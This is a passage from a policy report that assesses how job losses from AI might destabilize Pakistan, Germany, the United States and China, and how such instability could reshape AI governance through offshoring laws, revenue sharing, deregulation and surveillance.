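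Pakistan has a greater risk of breakdown. The army has ruled directly for more than 30 years in total, and no prime minister has completed a five-year term. A loss of export income or remittances could force the government to ask the IMF for another loan and to cut subsidies. Protests over fuel and food prices would then draw many more people than protests by freelance programmers, and few Pakistanis would blame AI.

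Pakistan's high score is hard to verify. If its government fell in 2028, the score would look correct even if AI had nothing to do with the fall. The score also comes mainly from the country's fragility and lack of unemployment benefits, which would make it vulnerable to almost any shock. For a question specifically about AI, Pakistan should probably rank below India.

South Africa's position is the least certain of the ten because its exposure score is an estimate. Job losses seem more likely to change how people vote than to cause political breakdown, since voters have already ended one party's majority and the courts and army have so far held firm. Local riots are also possible. AI might change little because a third of the labor force is already unemployed, or it might end the call center hiring that gives school leavers in Cape Town and Durban one of their few routes out of unemployment.

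### Germany and other rich democracies

Germany could have large job losses and still keep its score low, because almost all displaced workers would receive support. Riots on the scale of Kenya's or a forced change of government are very unlikely. The realistic danger is that voters turn further toward the Alternative for Germany or another anti-establishment party.

The scores are close to useless for judging the risk of electoral upsets, because the World Bank's indicator is barely affected by orderly elections and earlier research found that welfare spending did little to reduce the populist reaction to automation. If exposure is the main factor in such upsets, Germany ranks first of the ten countries and the United States second.

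Europe's politics appear to be becoming less stable even without AI job losses. Maplecroft found rising governance risks over five years in more than 60% of the 44 European countries it tracks, although it still considers the region very stable. AI job losses would add to existing disputes over immigration, energy prices and pensions.

Germany might also be safer than its exposure suggests, because millions of its workers will retire over the next decade. If AI took over a retiring clerk's work, nobody would need to be laid off. In a country with a younger population, such as Kenya, the same automation would leave fewer jobs for people about to start work.

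### The United States

The United States is nearly as exposed as Germany but gives its workers less protection. In Florida and North Carolina, unemployment benefits normally last only about 12 weeks. Many Americans also get their health insurance through an employer, so a layoff can leave a family facing medical bills without a wage. A laid-off American worker therefore has more reason to be angry at the government than a German one.

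She would probably express her anger first through elections. New parties rarely succeed in the American system, but an outsider can take over an existing party by winning its primaries, as Donald Trump did in 2016. A candidate who promised to tax AI companies or ban automated layoffs could come from either party. Scattered violence is also possible, and political breakdown is more likely than in Germany. In January 2021, a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming an election result, although the transfer of power went ahead.

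The score may understate the safety net, because Congress can strengthen it quickly. In March 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to many self-employed workers. The federal government can also borrow in its own currency and tax the American companies that profit most from AI.

Congress agreed on help in 2020 because the pandemic had an obvious beginning and almost everyone could see who had lost work. But job losses from AI may be gradual and disputed. If politicians spend three years arguing about whether AI, interest rates or immigration caused the losses, workers could use up their benefits long before Congress acts. The United States also adopts AI early, so it would have less time to learn from other countries' mistakes.

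### China

China is the hardest country to rank. It has no comparable exposure score, its government controls much of the relevant data, and people can rarely protest openly. Its added score of 0.44 is therefore little more than a guess.

The limited evidence suggests that the job shock in China could be large. Garg and colleagues rated a higher share of tasks as open to automation in China than in any of the other 123 countries they studied. Their measure covers robots as well as AI, so Chinese workers could lose factory and office jobs at the same time, and a laid-off clerk might struggle to find factory work.

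Young graduates in China are already under pressure. Official urban youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The government then stopped publishing the figure for several months and later introduced a new series that leaves out students. More than 12 million people now graduate from universities and colleges each year. Only about a fifth of unemployed people receive benefits, and new graduates usually haven't paid enough contributions to qualify.

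China's closest precedent for mass job losses is the reform of its state companies, which laid off more than 25 million workers between 1998 and 2002. In 2002 tens of thousands of them protested in the northeastern cities of Daqing and Liaoyang. The government paid some of the money the workers demanded, jailed several organizers and stayed in power. The protests remained local, partly because each group of workers had claims against its own employer or city.

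The most likely outcome now is a similar pattern of many small protests over wages and dismissals, which local officials try to settle or suppress before they spread. An electoral upset isn't possible. Breakdown seems unlikely as long as the Communist Party's leaders stay united and the security forces obey them.

China's government can also slow job losses by ordering state-owned companies to keep staff and pressing private ones to do the same, which the Philippine and US governments can't easily do. In December 2025, Beijing's labor authorities publicized an arbitration case in which a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker whose job AI had taken over. Such protection could keep people employed for years, but it would do less for graduates who have not yet found a job.

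There is still good reason to doubt China's low placing, because a lack of protest is weak evidence of what people think in a country where criticism is dangerous. The economist Timur Kuran used this problem to explain why almost nobody foresaw the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe. People who hid their anger didn't know how many others shared it, and once a few protested safely, many more joined them.

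Something like this happened in China on a small scale in November 2022. After years of strict pandemic controls, protests spread to several major cities within days, and the government abandoned most of the controls within weeks. Workers displaced by AI would find it harder to unite, because they would lose their jobs company by company, whereas a lockdown affects everyone in a city at once. But if they did unite, the government couldn't end their grievance as easily as it ended the lockdowns.

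## How instability could change AI governance

No international AI rule has yet changed because people lost their jobs to AI. If job losses did destabilize governments, some might restrict AI or stop companies from sending work abroad, and exposed countries might jointly demand compensation. Other governments might loosen their rules to attract investment, become too weak to negotiate, or use AI to watch their own citizens.

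### Laws against AI and offshoring

When voters lose their jobs to AI, politicians look for ways to restrict it. If a large economy then passes a law, other countries feel the effects even if they had no say in it. In the United States, restrictions are at the proposal stage. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt new AI data centers, as Chueri and Törnberg (2026) recount in *Meeting the Coming Wave*. Sanders had earlier released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years.

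Three other American proposals would matter more to the Philippines. Two target call centers abroad, and the third would tax many kinds of foreign services.

Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* in July 2025, and a House version followed in August. Gallego's office describes the bill in *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025). Employers would have to give the labor department 120 days' notice before moving call-center work abroad. The department would publicly list those employers, and they couldn't get new federal grants or guaranteed loans for five years. Customers who reached an AI or an agent abroad could ask for a person in the United States.

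Senator Bernie Moreno's *HIRE Act* (2025) would tax the work instead, charging companies 25% of what they pay foreigners for services that reach American consumers, even indirectly, according to Leddy's *Outsourcing Bill Catches Tax Community's Attention*. Supporters tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip a formal vote if nobody objects, according to McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025). Both bills were still in committee in mid-2026, according to HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

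The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone and cable companies, could limit their use of foreign call centers without Congress. In *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), it proposed capping the share of customer calls that these companies handle abroad, and asked whether 30% would be suitable. Companies would also have to tell customers when an agent is abroad and transfer the call to the United States on request. The public comment period ended in June 2026, and no final rule seems to have followed.

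### How a law for American workers could hurt Filipino ones

A law that makes Philippine agents more expensive doesn't necessarily bring their jobs to the United States, because companies can use AI instead. The research firm Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore agents cost today, according to HRD. American agents earn three to five times as much as offshore ones, according to Telangana Today (2026). Suppose Congress passes the 25% tax and resolving one problem costs the invented amounts below.

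| | Philippine agent | AI | American agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tax | $2.80 | $3.20 | $8.40 |
| With the tax | $3.50 | $3.20 | $8.40 |

The tax makes AI the cheapest choice, so the company replaces the Philippine agent it would otherwise have kept. The Philippines loses the job, no American gets it, and the US government collects no tax because the company no longer pays anyone abroad.

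The tax has this effect only when AI costs slightly more than the agent. If AI were already far cheaper, as in the earlier phone company example, the company would probably replace her anyway. The tax would shorten the time needed to recover the setup cost from three months to a little over two. If AI couldn't do the work, she would probably keep her job, since she would still cost less than half as much as an American.

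A cap on the share of calls answered abroad would eliminate Philippine jobs even where AI can't do the work. Suppose a phone company has 700 agents in the Philippines and 300 in the United States, and each handles the same number of calls. A 30% cap would allow only 300 agents in the Philippines, so 400 would lose their jobs. If AI took over half of those 400 agents' work, and its calls still counted toward the total, American centers would hire only 200 people, half the number who lost their jobs in the Philippines.

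The deadline could do as much damage as the cap, because every covered company would have to cut back at the same time. The FCC has asked whether to phase in the cap, which would give Philippine outsourcers more time to find other clients. The main proposal covers only phone, cable, satellite TV and related internet services, so banks and insurers could keep their agents in Manila.

The two largest supplier countries have objected to the FCC proposal. India's Nasscom told the FCC that the proposal unfairly targeted all foreign call centers (Larkin, 2026, *India-Based Call Center Group Pushes Back Against Proposed FCC Rules*). Collado-Buaron reports in *Philippine BPO Sector Braces as U.S. Moves to Pull Call Center Jobs* that the Philippine industry association wrote a paper with the American Chamber of Commerce of the Philippines. The Philippine government has also objected, and a Manila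 Bulletin editorial, *Protect IT-BPM’s global edge* (2026), supported it.

American companies that buy cheap phone support from the Philippines are useful allies in Washington for the Philippine government. But they would probably oppose it if it asked for slower automation, because AI could save them even more money than offshoring does.

Restrictions could also protect Philippine jobs. If Congress gave customers a right to speak to a person, and let companies choose where that person works, demand for agents in Manila might rise. Gallego's bill would let customers refuse AI, but it would send them to American agents. *US call center bill a threat to Pinoy BPO employees*, from the Philippine labor-rights group CTUHR, treats both the bill and AI as threats to the same jobs.

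### What politicians in 33 countries say about AI and work

In most parliaments, politicians who talk about AI and work are more interested in promoting AI than in restricting it or compensating the people it displaces. Chueri and Törnberg's September 2026 study is the broadest evidence on this so far.

Researchers collected about 1.5 million speeches from the lower or only houses of 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A keyword search in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. A language model then identified 5,317 that linked AI to work, and recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. The model's labels for whether a speech concerned AI and work matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time. In a separate set of 190 speeches chosen because they were difficult to classify, the match rate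 was 85.8%.

| What speakers wanted | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Promote AI and invest in it | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict it | 21.8% |
| Train people | 20.6% |
| Compensate people who lose out | 2.3% |

The largest share of the demand for regulation (36.1%) concerned copyright and protection for artists and the media, rather than call centers or offices. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2% of the demand for regulation, or only about 6% of everything speakers asked for.

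Radical-left parties described AI as a threat in about nine out of ten speeches that took a clear view, and mostly wanted to regulate it. Radical-right parties sounded much like other parties on the right, which described AI as an opportunity at least 80% of the time. This is a little surprising because workers exposed to robots have tended to move toward the radical right. Governing parties were also friendlier to AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology, country and year.

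These findings suggest that governments won't restrict AI without strong pressure, but the evidence comes from a period with few visible job losses. Chueri and Törnberg acknowledge that displacement could strengthen demands for compensation or give the radical right a new cause. They also found that speeches linking AI to work are still rare, though their share rose from about one in 520 in 2023 to about one in 170 in early 2026.

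The study may understate the political reaction to lost jobs. Its search would miss politicians who blame foreign call centers without mentioning AI or automation. Its American data exclude the Senate, where Gallego, Justice and Moreno introduced their bills. The study covers India, Kenya, South Africa, the United States and Germany, but not the Philippines or the other four comparison countries.

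### Could exposed countries bargain together?

Suppose American companies cut their call-center contracts in the Philippines, India, Jamaica and South Africa in the same year. The four governments could jointly demand, for example, money for retraining, cheap access to AI, or a limit on how quickly clients may automate. They would need to offer something in return that the AI companies or those companies' home governments wanted enough to agree.

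The closest precedent for compensating countries exposed to AI job losses is compensation for climate damage. Small island states began asking for it in 1991. Governments agreed to create a fund in 2022, and three years later donors had pledged less than $1 billion, all of it voluntary. Countries exposed to AI would have a weaker case, because scientists can measure whose emissions warm the planet, but economists can't yet say how many jobs AI has eliminated, even in the United States.

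Some exposed countries have leverage over AI companies because they have many users, but a company won't pay more to stay in a market than the market is worth. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, although many of them pay nothing. If AI companies earned $12 a year from each resident, India would be worth about $17.5 billion a year to them and Jamaica about $34 million. Those amounts equal about 7% of India's technology exports and 4% of Jamaica's outsourcing exports. On these numbers, even India couldn't use its market to recover a large loss of exports. It could more realistically win cheaper access, training programs or local data centers.

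Threatening to withhold labor wouldn't work either, since clients would only automate sooner.

Exposed countries have enough votes to pass resolutions in the UN General Assembly. In February 2026 it approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. But its resolutions don't bind companies or governments, and most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China had 15%.

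Trade law has also done little for small countries that sell services to Americans. Antigua and Barbuda won a case at the World Trade Organization against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept the restrictions.

Exposed countries may compete with each other instead of cooperating. A contract that Manila loses might go to Nairobi or Bengaluru, and each government might prefer its own deal with the United States. In July 2025 the Philippines negotiated alone over American tariffs on its goods and got the threatened rate reduced from 20% to 19%.

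### Job losses on the international agenda

Several international processes touch on AI and jobs, but none requires a company to keep a worker or a foreign government to compensate one.

| Process | What it does about jobs | Whom it binds | How exposed countries take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| India AI Impact Summit (February 2026) | AI companies promised to publish usage data, and governments endorsed a declaration that covers skills | Nobody | India was the host |
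| UN scientific panel on AI | Writes an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Nobody | The 40 members include a Filipino and an Indian, who serve as individuals |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Includes social and economic effects among its topics | Nobody | All UN members may attend |
| ILO | Sets standards on dismissal and social security | Countries that ratify a convention | Governments, employers and unions all vote |
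| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | No specific proposal on job losses so far | Nobody yet | India and South Africa belong to the G20 |

The companies' promise in New Delhi to release anonymized data on how people use AI could be the most useful of these in practice. The data is meant to help governments study AI's effects on jobs and skills. But the promise is voluntary, and companies can choose what to release. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI already publish national figures, but Murugan and colleagues note that these are different kinds of statistics. For example, Microsoft gives the share of working-age people who use AI, while OpenAI only ranks countries.

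National usage figures would also not show the change that matters most to the Philippine government. When an American phone company replaces its Philippine agents with AI, the increase in AI use appears in the American figures. Philippine officials need to know how much of their customer service American companies give to AI, and how fast that share is growing. An exposed government could reasonably ask for this data at the next summit, since providing it would cost the companies little.

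The UN panel can't recommend particular policies, but if it produced a credible estimate of how many jobs AI had displaced in each country, governments seeking compensation would have a much stronger case. The first UN dialogue was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second is due in New York in 2027, so exposed countries at least have a regular place to raise the issue.

ILO conventions are binding only on countries that ratify them. The 1982 convention on dismissal generally requires employers to consult workers' representatives and notify the authorities before dismissing people for technological reasons. The Philippines, India, the United States and Germany haven't ratified it. Even if they did, the duty would fall only on the direct employer, so an American company that canceled its contract with an outsourcing company in Manila wouldn't have to consult the workers who lost their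 jobs.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on November 30, 2026. Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and wants members to agree through the compact on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Job losses could fit under "beneficial use" if India or South Africa pressed to include them. The Philippines, Pakistan, Kenya, Jamaica and Tajikistan aren't G20 members, although the African Union, which includes Kenya, is, and Britain could invite nonmembers as guests. G20 agreements are political promises, so even a compact that mentioned jobs probably couldn't force anyone to pay.

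### Sharing AI revenue across borders

The most detailed existing plan for sharing big companies' profits comes from tax negotiations at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It would let countries tax part of the profit of very large companies according to where their customers are:

T = t · s · 0.25 · (P − 0.1·R)

Here T is the tax a country collects, t is its tax rate, s is its share of the company's sales, and P and R are the company's profit and revenue. Only profit above 10% of revenue counts, and customers' countries share a quarter of it.

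An AI company with $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit would have $20 billion of profit above the threshold, and its customers' countries could tax $5 billion of that. If the Philippines accounted for 1% of sales and taxed its share at 25%, it would collect $12.5 million a year. That is less than 3% of the direct tax loss in the earlier scenario, in which the Philippines loses 30% of its outsourced services. The Philippines would need to collect the same tax from 184 such companies to pay the displaced workers 60% of their wages for a year.

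The formula would also send money to the wrong countries. If an American phone company replaces its agents in Manila with AI, its AI purchases count toward the United States' share, and the Philippines gets nothing for the exports it loses. An AI company that spends all its revenue on new data centers might also report no profit to share.

A plan that paid countries for lost exports would fit the problem better, but someone would have to decide how much of the loss AI had caused. The OECD plan has stalled even without that complication, mainly because it needs American support. UN members are negotiating a separate tax convention, which is due in 2027 and includes a protocol on services sold across borders. The United States walked out of those talks in February 2025. Without American participation, other countries could still tax sales within their own borders, but they couldn't easily tax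 the profits of companies based in California.

AI companies could also voluntarily commit to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this "windfall clause" in 2020. In one illustrative schedule, a company would give away 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and a much larger share of profits above that. One percent of world output is more than $1 trillion, several times the largest annual profit any company has made. The clause might matter if AI transformed the world economy, but the Philippines could lose its call centers long before that happened.

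### Automation as a matter of political stability

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats rapid automation as a threat to political stability, and stability as part of a country's strength. It contrasts AI with the Industrial Revolution, which was disruptive even though people and institutions had decades to adapt. AI could improve faster than people can retrain, and safety nets designed for trouble in one industry might fail if many industries shed workers at once.

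One proposal combines a value-added tax on AI services with rebates to citizens. Because a later government could stop the payments, the proposal would also give citizens some power over AI itself. Each citizen would get a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that person could activate or rent out. Citizens could then refuse to supply computing power, much as workers can refuse to supply labor.

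The argument about speed is reasonable and fits the difference between losing jobs over two years and over ten. But Hendrycks and colleagues say little about how unemployment leads to instability. Elections, police violence and the army's loyalty seem to have mattered at least as much in past cases as the number of people out of work.

The compute keys are meant to address a weakness of cash payments, but a government willing to cut off money might also seize a data center or pass a law that cancels the keys. They would offer lasting protection only if ignoring them were technically difficult or economically damaging. People would also have to withhold their computing power together to have much influence, which is the same problem unions face.

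Neither proposal would do much for the Philippines. If the United States taxed AI services, it would collect money when an American phone company replaced its Philippine agents with AI, but the rebates would go to Americans. A Filipino's key would be useful only if the Philippines had computing power or a foreign government promised to honor the key. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention "negotiated benefit-sharing" among countries, but only as part of a possible future agreement to develop superintelligence slowly.

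Treating stability as part of competitiveness could also encourage governments to pursue AI faster. The strategy predicts that economic power will increasingly depend on access to AI chips. A government that believed this while losing tax revenue and votes might decide it needed more AI as soon as possible.

### Looser rules in exchange for growth

A country that has lost jobs and export income needs new investment. AI companies can choose where to build data centers, so they can ask for tax breaks, cheap electricity or weaker rules. If one country agrees, its neighbors have more reason to do the same, and a common international standard becomes harder to reach.

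Governments already make such offers without a jobs crisis. India's 2026 budget gave a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centers. This makes India an unlikely leader of a campaign to tax AI companies' profits. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the European Union's rules for high-risk AI, partly to help European companies compete. Those rules cover AI that employers use to hire, monitor or dismiss people.

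Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties are friendlier to AI than other parties, which is consistent with this, although nobody has shown that economic distress makes a government loosen its AI rules. Loosening rules to attract data centers could also disappoint voters, because a large data center usually employs at most a few hundred people once it is built, too few to replace the jobs lost when a call-center district closes.

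The opposite outcome is at least as plausible in a democracy. Voters who associate AI with layoffs and higher electricity bills could punish a government that subsidized it. Local campaigns against data centers may be an early sign of this. A government might then subsidize AI companies while restricting how employers use AI.

### Governments too weak to negotiate or enforce

A political crisis can also leave a country without anyone to make or enforce AI rules. Ministers lose their posts, parliament stops passing laws, and regulators lose staff to budget cuts. Foreign governments then have no one to negotiate with who can make a lasting commitment. Nepal's cabinet approved a national AI policy in August 2025, and protesters brought down the government the next month. The country then had no elected lower house for about six months, so legislation to back the policy had to wait.

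A political crisis did not stop South Korea from passing one of the world's first comprehensive AI laws. In December 2024 its president declared martial law, and parliament impeached him less than two weeks later. Parliament passed the AI law on December 26, during the crisis, with support from both main parties. Civil servants had already done much of the work. A crisis may therefore do less harm to AI governance where institutions function well and the parties already agree.

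The consequences for the rest of the world depend mostly on which government is in trouble. If the Philippine government were paralyzed, Filipinos would lose an advocate in Washington and at the UN, but AI development would hardly change. A long crisis in the United States could disrupt export controls, safety testing and any agreement with China. Instability in a smaller country could also matter if AI chips were smuggled through it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track advanced AI chips to keep them from terrorists and hostile regimes, which requires customs officers and inspectors to keep working during a crisis.

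### Surveillance as a response to unrest

A ruler who fears protests can use AI to identify people in crowds, read their messages and find organizers before a march begins. If the system works, the ruler comes to depend on it and has a reason to oppose any treaty that would limit it.

The best evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology for the police after unrest. To test whether the technology worked, they looked at the weather, because people protest more when it is good. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology. This is fairly convincing because the police can't control the weather, but those places may also have strengthened their police in other ways.

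In related research, the same group found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy facial-recognition technology from China, especially in years of unrest. Unrest over job losses could therefore increase demand for surveillance in one country and profits for the companies that supply it in another.

AI could also weaken one of the main limits on repression, which is that rulers depend on people who can refuse orders. Governments in Tunisia and Bangladesh fell partly because soldiers wouldn't protect them. A government that uses camera systems to find organizers and arrest them early may never need to ask soldiers to fire on a crowd. It would still need police to make the arrests, so AI would reduce its dependence on other people but not end it.

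International rules leave plenty of room for such uses. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI doesn't require governments to apply it to activities that protect national security, and the European Union's AI law has a similar exception. A government can often describe a large protest as a security threat.

Surveillance can also provoke the people it is meant to frighten. In a dispute unrelated to jobs, Hungary's parliament passed a law in March 2025 that let the government ban the Budapest Pride march and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. That June, the march drew the largest crowd in its history.
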